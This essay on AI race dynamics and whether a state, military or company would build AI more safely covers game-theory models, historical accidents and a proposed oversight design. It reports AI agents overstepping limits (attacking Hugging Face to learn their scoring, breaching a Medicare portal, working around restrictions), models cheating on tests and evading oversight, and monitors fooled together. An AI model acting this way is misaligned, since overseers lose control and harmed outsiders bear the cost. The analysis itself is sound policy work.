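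Adding teams usually increases the danger, as it does in every row of the table. The one exception arises when each team knows only its own capability. The weakest teams then take the biggest risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors than against one. This lowers the overall risk only when skill matters much more than haste. For example, if hostility is 0.5 and capability ranges from 0 to 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2 percent to about half a percent. People often cite this model for the opposite conclusion, that more builders mean more danger.

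These results give limited reason to oppose making developers disclose what their best AI models can do. The teams in this model choose their level of safety only once, while real developers can watch each other for years and respond.

Fudenberg and Koh allow for this, and in their model secrecy makes restraint harder. Two firms can hold back because each knows that if it cheats, the other will start racing again. If new models stay hidden inside the firms, a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival notices, so it has more to gain from cheating. Unreleased models already do much of the research at Anthropic and OpenAI. Disclosure is therefore most useful where developers have agreed, openly or tacitly, to go slowly. Without such an agreement, they may only learn from it how close the race is.

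### What later models change

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race when the danger is below a certain level and hold back when it is above a second, higher level. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do. Faster progress in safety research and greater patience both make restraint easier.

But profit-seeking firms can prefer to race even when the danger is greater than most other people would accept. Suppose that racing makes both firms' profits grow by 10 percent a year, and that safety research advances half as fast as racing firms do. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, even two firms that trusted each other completely would do better by racing unless the risk of disaster was above about 5 percent a year. This calculation counts only the firms' lost profits, not the harm to everyone else.

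Gan tries to measure how much competition speeds up AI development. In his model, labs divide their computing power between customers, safety research and improving their AI, and the first to finish the race is more likely to win a large commercial prize. The race starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With three competing labs, it takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If a rule set the same cap on the computing power each lab could spend on improving its AI, the cap that is best for the labs themselves would lengthen the race to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1 percent.

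The labs race because each gets the full benefit of arriving early but bears only part of the danger it adds. Competition for the prize accounts for most of the difference in risk. Each lab races harder when there are more of them. If one lab slows down alone, the others slow down less than it does, so the risk falls much less than it would under a rule that applied to all of them.

Gan set up the model so that competing labs would take 18 months, so it can't be used to confirm that they would. It is more useful for comparing policies. Requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would cut the risk only to about 54 percent. The White House accord would not slow the labs, because it audits their safety without limiting their speed. The labs would slow to the same pace as under the common rule if they immediately published everything they learned about improving AI,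 because none of them could then get ahead and each would bear all the danger that its own research added. By the same reasoning, a lone developer would also go slowly, because it would have nobody to beat. But Gan acknowledges that published research would reach foreign rivals, and a lone American developer would still have to compete with them.

Uncertainty about which methods will work also makes racing less tempting, because a country gains less by cutting safety to go faster. The most capable team in *Racing to the Precipice* always wins, but Roussel and colleagues allow for this technological uncertainty, which they call *σ*. If two equal countries compete and only one races, the one that races has a 73 percent chance of winning when *σ* is 0.15, but only a 56 percent chance when *σ* is 0.6.

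Real people may not behave as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a game in which they could choose safe or unsafe development. Those who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and players also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. Their general attitude to risk did not fully explain their behaviour. A game is weak evidence about governments, but this one suggests that relying on a large lead could be a mistake. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a rival that is far behind gives up, but a real rival might choose unsafe development instead, and then the leader's own caution would not be enough to keep the world safe.

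### The unilateralist's curse

The unilateralist's curse, which Rendall and colleagues fear among states, can make extra builders dangerous even if none of them is competing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who all want what is best for everyone. Each can take some action alone and has to judge whether it would do more good than harm. If it would be harmful, most will probably see that and refrain, but the action goes ahead if even one of them gets it wrong.

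If each of *N* developers has a probability *p* of wrongly going ahead, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If *p* is 10 percent, that chance is 10 percent for one developer, 41 percent for five and 65 percent for ten.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a decision of this kind in 1939, when he realised that splitting uranium atoms could cause an enormous explosion. At first he told nobody. When war broke out, fear of a German bomb led him to confide in colleagues, which started the British atomic bomb project. Other physicists had probably made the same discovery and kept quiet. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project because he thought he had overestimated the German threat.

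The formula exaggerates the danger if developers tend to make the same mistakes, as companies with similar methods and overlapping staff probably do. If they all reached the same judgement every time, adding developers would make no difference to the danger. The middle column below assumes that they all share one judgement half the time and judge independently the rest of the time.

| Developers | Independent judgements | Shared half the time | Always shared |
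|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 38% | 10% |

Developers' judgements may become more alike if they use AI to decide whether the next model is safe. Trammell notes that copies of the same model have very similar biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. A thousand copies of a model reviewing its successor could therefore all miss the same flaw. A monopoly would have this problem too, since a single project would probably rely on a single family of models.

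Several developers can make better decisions than one if they decide together. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, and agree to go ahead only if a majority is in favour. The vote would be wrong only if at least three of them made the same mistake, and the chance of that is under 1 percent. A monopolist with the same error rate would be wrong 10 percent of the time. If the five relied on a single shared judgement half the time, the vote would be wrong about 5 percent of the time, still less often than the monopolist.

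Biologists did something similar in 1974. A large group of American researchers paused some experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss the dangers together. The pause lasted until researchers agreed on guidelines at a conference in February 1975. They did this without merging their laboratories, but they had far less money at stake than today's largest AI companies.

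Developers could reduce the curse without a vote by demanding stronger evidence before they acted. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online reply to Bostrom and colleagues, objects that people wrongly treat the curse as a flaw in all collective action, regardless of what the participants are like. Bostrom and colleagues themselves calculate how much more cautious a rational person should be. In their example, when two people could act, each should do so only if the benefit looks greater than about half the typical error in estimating it. When four could act, the benefit should look at least as large as the typical error. But each person needs some idea of how many others could act, and a developer that expects competitors to go ahead may become less cautious because it wants to get there first.

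Another critic argues from history in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from people who ignored what everyone else thought, but they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. The historical record is also a poor guide to superintelligence because the world survived its earlier mistakes.

The unilateralist's curse can also prevent a halt. If ten countries all had to sign a halt, and each had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing, there would be a 65 percent chance that at least one refused. A monopolist could stop without anyone else's agreement.

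### If a merger makes the rival speed up

In the models, a true monopoly is less risky if its builder takes full care once it has no rivals and its judgement is no worse than other developers' would be. But the state projects proposed so far would merge only American or allied developers. China could still compete, so the result would be a two-way race.

A merger would still end the race between American companies, and it might increase the American lead. In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, if the merger raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 while hostility stayed at 0.5, the risk of disaster would fall from 60 to 40 percent. But if the project alarmed China and hostility rose to 1, the risk would be 70 percent, higher than before the merger despite the larger lead. In this model, a merger reduces the risk only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases hostility.

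Forethought thinks China could respond by speeding up its own work, so the lead might not grow. If China made up three months of a six-month lead, the American project would have half as long to spend on safety. With research running ten times faster, the three months lost would also equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

Reducing the number of developers would still help with the unilateralist's curse. If five American companies and one Chinese developer each had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly going ahead, the total risk would be 47 percent. Merging the American companies would leave two developers and a risk of 19 percent. This assumes that the merger makes neither developer more reckless. If the race between them raised each one's chance of a mistake to 27 percent, the benefit of the merger would disappear. If the developers' judgements were partly correlated,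 a smaller increase would cancel the benefit, because the total risk from six developers would have been lower to begin with.

Regulating every American company instead of merging them would give China less to fear, but neither would bind China. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when everyone follows their own country's laws, the unilateralist's curse still applies between countries, because the country that thinks best of an idea is most likely to allow it.

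## Whether a military, a civilian agency or a company would be more careful

Merging the American developers into a state project would make AI safer only if the project were at least as careful as the companies it replaced. Supporters expect it to be more careful because it would have nothing to sell, while opponents expect it to be less careful because fewer outsiders could see its mistakes.

Experts already disagreed about this when AGI seemed far away. In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel asked 21 people at an AGI conference how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if an open-source project, the US military or a private company built the first AI that could pass as human in conversation. Only four gave the same estimate for all three. The rest thought the builder mattered but reached no consensus, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*.

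*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) mentions a poll in which a slight majority of AI researchers thought the US military was the institution most likely to produce harmful AI. Those who considered the military fairly safe pointed to its moral constraints, its experience with security and its reluctance to build weapons that might backfire. The military's record with other dangerous technologies is a partial test of these claims.

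### What each builder stands to lose

A company makes money by selling access to its models and loses customers when a competitor's are better. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September while conceding that the model still sometimes tried to evade human oversight. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI wanted to retake the technical lead before a planned public sale of shares. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some outside testers complain that they now get far less time to test models before release.

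The threat of lawsuits encourages companies to be careful. The Los Angeles Times reported in November that California had sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging inadequate safeguards. But a company cannot lose more than it owns, which limits this incentive. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. That would save the world $100 billion on average but save the shareholders only $1 billion, so they would have no financial reason to spend more than $1 billion on it.

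A government would lose more than a company in a catastrophe, but it is harder to sue. Americans can sue the federal government only where Congress allows it, and Congress has excluded most policy decisions and wartime combat. People in Utah who blamed their cancers on fallout from nuclear tests lost in court largely because of the exclusion for policy decisions. They got compensation only after Congress passed a special law in 1990.

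A civilian agency can be in a hurry even without customers or an enemy. The night before NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its boosters warned that cold weather might stop the rubber seals from working. Their managers overruled them, NASA went ahead, and all seven astronauts died. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

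A military has the strongest reason to hurry if it believes an enemy is also building self-improving AI. Katzke and Futerman expect a race to force a state project to work quickly and in secret.

### Danzig's warning to the military

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, thinks militaries should expect to lose control of some of what they build. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), written for the Center for a New American Security, he accepts that the United States has good reasons to want better technology than its enemies, but argues that having it is not the same as being secure.

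Danzig argues from experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks that accidents with new technologies are inevitable. These technologies are complex and hard to understand, and they interact in ways their designers did not foresee. The usual justification for technological superiority is that it deters enemies, but deterrence does not prevent accidents. Other countries also tend to copy a new technology soon after it appears, often with lower safety standards and smaller safety budgets. He therefore expects the pursuit of superiority to increase the risk of losing control, and he sees no way to measure that risk reliably or to stop it from growing.

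Armed forces often promise that a human will make the final decision, but Danzig thinks this helps little and will help less over time. Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018) explains that a commander who gets all his information from a computer cannot independently check its recommendations. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile battery's computer misidentified a British jet as an enemy, the operator did not overrule it in time, and both of the jet's crew members died. The US Army then ordered its batteries off automatic mode, but one unit misunderstood an order and switched it back on, and a US Navy pilot was killed.

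Most of this applies to companies too. Frontier models are just as hard to understand at OpenAI as they would be at the Pentagon, and people at Anthropic already review only a tiny fraction of what its agents do. Danzig does identify one problem that only militaries have. They cannot fully test a weapon against an enemy who is trying to surprise them, whereas car companies can test self-driving cars on public roads. This problem matters less for AI that does research inside a data centre, unless the same project also builds weapons.

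Danzig thinks the American military puts immense effort into preparing for hostile acts and too little into preparing for mistakes. A state AI project meant mainly to beat China might have the same priorities, with excellent defences against spies and weaker ones against its own models. Danzig also wants the United States to help its opponents avoid accidents, since a virus or AI system that escaped abroad could harm Americans. A secret military project would find it especially difficult to give that help.

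But security agencies sometimes ask questions that a company might not. When Jason Matheny ran IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, he had a checklist for new programmes. He used it to ask how quickly a rival or a terrorist group could turn the technology into a weapon, whether America would regret developing it if someone stole it, and how foreign spies might misinterpret the work.

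Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* that self-improving AI would seek military power even if civilians built it. They think an AI with worldwide goals, even one that wanted to help people, would need to overcome anyone who might stop it, including its creators, governments and other AIs. They also expect a military project to improve its AI faster, because people would cooperate with it, but to give the AI distorted values.

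Their argument assumes that the AI has goals without limits, which a careful developer would try to avoid. Their evidence that good aims can lead to military ones consists mostly of historical examples, such as Christian empires that went to war despite preaching love. If they are right, a civilian agency would offer less protection than the word "civilian" suggests, though a military would still be more likely to connect its AI to weapons.

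### Bombs, anthrax and submarine reactors

The Manhattan Project is a clear example of a state checking for a catastrophe before taking a risk. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite the nitrogen in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that the fireball would lose energy faster than the reaction could produce it, so the fire would die out. Arthur Compton, one of the project's scientific leaders, said in a 1959 interview that even a chance of about three in a million of such a catastrophe would have been too high to go ahead.

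The online essay *Principles for the AGI Race* applies a similar standard to AI. It considers the first atomic test acceptable because the evidence of safety was overwhelming, but says a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom would probably have been too high. Hinton's estimate for AI is at least a hundred times higher.

The physicists could calculate the danger because they knew which reactions to examine and roughly how fast those reactions went. Nobody has comparable equations for an AI model's goals. Even in nuclear physics, a wrong assumption could ruin a careful calculation. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons, because they assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. It yielded 15 megatons, and according to Breaking Defense, the fallout contaminated more than 600 people.

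The record of handling finished weapons is mixed too. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. None caused a nuclear explosion, though some scattered radioactive material. In 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding, and his finding stayed secret until 2013.

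Bombs have several safety devices so that one can work when others fail. If three devices each fail one time in ten, and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. Safeguards on an AI may be much less independent, because a model able to deceive one monitor could probably deceive another of the same kind. Three monitors that each fail one time in ten could then all fail together close to one time in ten.

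Secrecy did more harm in the Soviet Union. In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The laboratory belonged to a weapons programme that violated a treaty the country had signed, so officials had an extra reason to lie. The United States is more open, but it also hid how close the bomb accident in North Carolina came to disaster. A secret AI project could hide its accidents from people who might help prevent others.

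The US naval reactor programme is the strongest evidence that a military can be careful. By its own count, its reactors have run for a combined total of more than 7,000 years without a reactor accident. A single office, shared by the Navy and the Energy Department, is responsible for the reactors from design to disposal. Its director normally serves for eight years, long enough to have to deal with the results of earlier decisions. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who founded the programme, personally interviewed the officers who wanted to run the reactors.

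The Soviet navy used reactors for the same purpose and had a much worse record. Eight men died of radiation within weeks of an accident on the submarine K-19 in 1961, nine died after an accident on K-27 in 1968, and an explosion during refuelling killed ten in 1985. Both builders were militaries, and each feared the other, so the difference must come largely from how they worked and the governments they worked under.

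A similar safety record would be harder to establish for self-improving AI. The Navy built up 7,000 reactor-years without an accident by running many similar reactors over several decades. Even that record is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate as high as about one accident in every 2,300 reactor-years. An AI project would train a few models, each more capable than the last, so the good behaviour of earlier models would be weaker evidence that later ones are safe.

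### The companies' record in 2026

OpenAI had the most serious known accident of the year. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the outside investigation, reports that about 1,200 of the company's agents used an unauthorised message board during a cybersecurity test between 7 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and declined to take part.

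OpenAI let two staff members from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spend a total of six days in its offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. A secret state project would probably allow less outside scrutiny, but OpenAI set the terms. One commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the investigation called those terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

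The National Transportation Safety Board investigates airline accidents well partly because it does not run an airline. If the government built the AI, it would both operate the AI and investigate its failures, unless Congress created a separate body with its own access to the AI. A supervised company at least starts out separate from the government that investigates it.

Companies have also been slow to report accidents. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

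In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam and complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it. Anthropic said the overall impact was minimal, but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

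These delays lasted months, compared with 13 years for Sverdlovsk. But the comparison is unfair to governments, because it covers only accidents that eventually became known, and governments have had much longer to reveal theirs. Companies may be hiding others. Several of this year's cases became known partly because the victim was an outsider who could complain. An accident that stayed inside a company's own network might never become public.

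Organisations other than OpenAI and Anthropic have also had this problem. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* reports that a Meta model carried out a similar attack, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real target while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing it. The institute is part of the British government, so even a government body whose job is AI safety did not keep the model within its test. But Anthropic had trained the model, so the case gives little evidence of how a government would train its own.

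### Why two Google models behave so differently

Tests of the models themselves give a more direct comparison between developers. The AI safety company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by passing an automatic check without doing the work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* averages each model's results over 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists some of the best and worst results from the first release.

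| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The two Google models are about 55 percentage points apart, which is more than the gap between OpenAI's model and xAI's. Both came from the same company, with the same owners and legal duties, so none of these can explain the difference. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, thinks models often learn to cheat during training, when a developer rewards them for passing a check and they find a way to pass it without doing the task. If Gray Swan is right, a developer can greatly reduce cheating by changing how it trains its models.

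The Google comparison does not prove this, because Gemini 3.8 Flash also belongs to an earlier generation and to Google's line of faster, cheaper models. However, greater ability does not reliably make models more honest. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often, though they do cheat in more sophisticated ways.

There is also some evidence that the developer matters. OpenAI's models took the first four places in Gray Swan's ranking, and two Anthropic models tied at 4.1 percent. Models from one company probably share training methods, so they may behave well or badly in similar ways until the company changes those methods.

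A developer's rank can also change with the test. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, three earlier OpenAI models cheated in 11.4 to 14.1 percent of cybersecurity tests run by the UK institute, AISI, while Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1 percent. Each model had 475 runs, so chance could explain the difference between 9.1 and 11.4 percent. AISI's use of "cheating" doesn't necessarily imply that a model meant to deceive anyone. On another Gray Swan test, which measures resistance to malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, attackers succeeded against two Gemini 4 models only 2.3 and 2.5 percent of the time.

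Even the lowest cheating rate is too high for an AI that does most of a company's research. An agent with a 0.8 percent chance of cheating each time it faces a situation like those in the test has a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 such situations. At a rate of 4.1 percent, that chance rises to 98 percent.

All the models in these tests came from companies, so we cannot tell from the results whether a government would do better. A state project that hired OpenAI's researchers would probably start with OpenAI's training methods. It would improve on them only if its managers gave the researchers more time or different goals.

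### Skill and the power to stop

Careful development requires people who can recognise a dangerous model. Danzig has recently argued that the Pentagon's rigid, divided structure makes it undervalue cybersecurity and AI, according to ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. A government could hire the companies' experts, but it would also need independent people to check their work, and few such people exist. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of some basic ideas about catastrophic AI risk, so appointing famous professors to an oversight board would not be enough. If the government hired METR's staff to do the checking, it would lose one of the few outside organisations able to criticise its project.

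The builder must also be willing to stop. OpenAI shut down its training service in July, and Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. The blog post *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* attributes this pause to what Anthropic had discovered about its training data and the behaviour it was teaching. Both stops were partial, and the companies continued to develop AI. No company scored above C- in a safety index reported by Forkast. The index's reviewers complained that leading companies had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models approached dangerous limits.

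The government's record is no more encouraging. The Manhattan Project began largely out of fear of a German bomb, but it continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945 and tested its bomb in July. The United States was still at war with Japan, which gave it a different reason to continue. By the time Germany surrendered, the project had also employed well over 100,000 people and was close to success. An AI project that had cost hundreds of billions of dollars could be equally hard to stop if its leaders discovered that China was not racing after all.

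### A safer design for a state project

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse tries to deal with these problems in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. She takes no position on whether the government should create such a project. If it does, she thinks the project should keep reassessing how hard it is to make AI pursue the goals people intend, and be ready to abandon the race if it looks too hard. She also thinks it should plan from the start for success, including how to use its advantage without violence or taking away other countries' sovereignty, though she accepts that this may be impossible.

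Her design has seven safety features. She wrote them for a government, but companies could adopt several of them.

| Feature | What the project would do | Could a company do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Tell leaders quickly about dangerous abilities and protect staff who disagree | Yes |
| Pauses | Let technical staff stop a training run, and require evidence of safety before each new stage | Yes, but competitors might continue |
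| Expert board | Give independent experts legal power to block training or internal use | Partly, since owners could overrule or replace the board |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Have one team test the precautions and another estimate the danger | Yes |
| Intelligence and crisis planning | Track rival countries and prepare for theft, threats of war or a coup | Only the planning |
| Verification | Develop ways to check that countries obey an AI treaty | Only the technology |
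| Limits on automated research | Restrict how much AI can speed up research and what it can decide | Yes, at the cost of speed |

Staff would report on their models at regular intervals, whenever computing power grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Urgent warnings would travel through a system like CRITIC, which carries intelligence alerts to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. Someone who disagreed with a safety decision could have another person argue their case to a panel, so that their managers would not know who had complained.

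Any technical employee who saw an imminent danger could ask a designated colleague to halt the training run. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within an hour, the employee might have to justify the halt to the audit and risk teams, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior staff. Toyota similarly lets any worker stop a production line by pulling a cord. A saboteur could abuse this power, but the need for senior approval would limit the delay to about an hour.

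The project would also need the board's permission before training a model, after the main part of training, before using the model internally and before giving it more access. Each time, the technical staff would have to show that the next step was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. The board would have to approve a model for internal use before that model could start work on its successor. Since its July accident, OpenAI has similarly required a model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it, but OpenAI itself decides what counts as passing.

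Hastings-Woodhouse wants a board of civilian technical experts whose authority comes from Congress. She would model its appointments on those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons plants. The safety board has up to five members, no more than three of them from the same party, and the Senate has to confirm them. The Energy Department can reject the safety board's recommendations, but the AI project would have to obey the AI board. In that respect the AI board would be more like the commission, whose five members make binding rules for nuclear reactors. To limit the AI board's power, she would let it judge only whether a step was technically safe, and leave decisions about how to use the AI to others.

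The people who estimated the danger would work separately from those who decided how much danger to accept. Feynman's discovery that NASA's managers and engineers gave very different odds of losing a shuttle shows why this could help. The people who tracked China's progress would also work separately from the team building the AI, because that team might exaggerate the Chinese threat to justify going faster. Companies could easily copy the first separation, but they have no spies and would still depend on governments for secret information about China.

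The limit on automated research would be the most burdensome feature. Hastings-Woodhouse estimates that if AI made research 30 times faster, people might need to spend at least 30 times as many hours reviewing it. A project with 100 full-time reviewers would then need at least 3,000. AI could do some of the reviewing, but only once the project had good evidence that the AI was trustworthy. Companies now review far less than this, so a strict limit would slow them immediately.

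Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a government project would find such rules easier to keep, because it would have no American competitors. She notes that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it. But a state project could use competition with China as a similar excuse. She also doubts that anyone will be able to make a convincing safety case for much more capable models by the time the project could train them, so she expects pauses to be necessary. The board would then have to pause a project that the government had created to go faster, and Congress could take away the board's power to do so if China seemed to be catching up.
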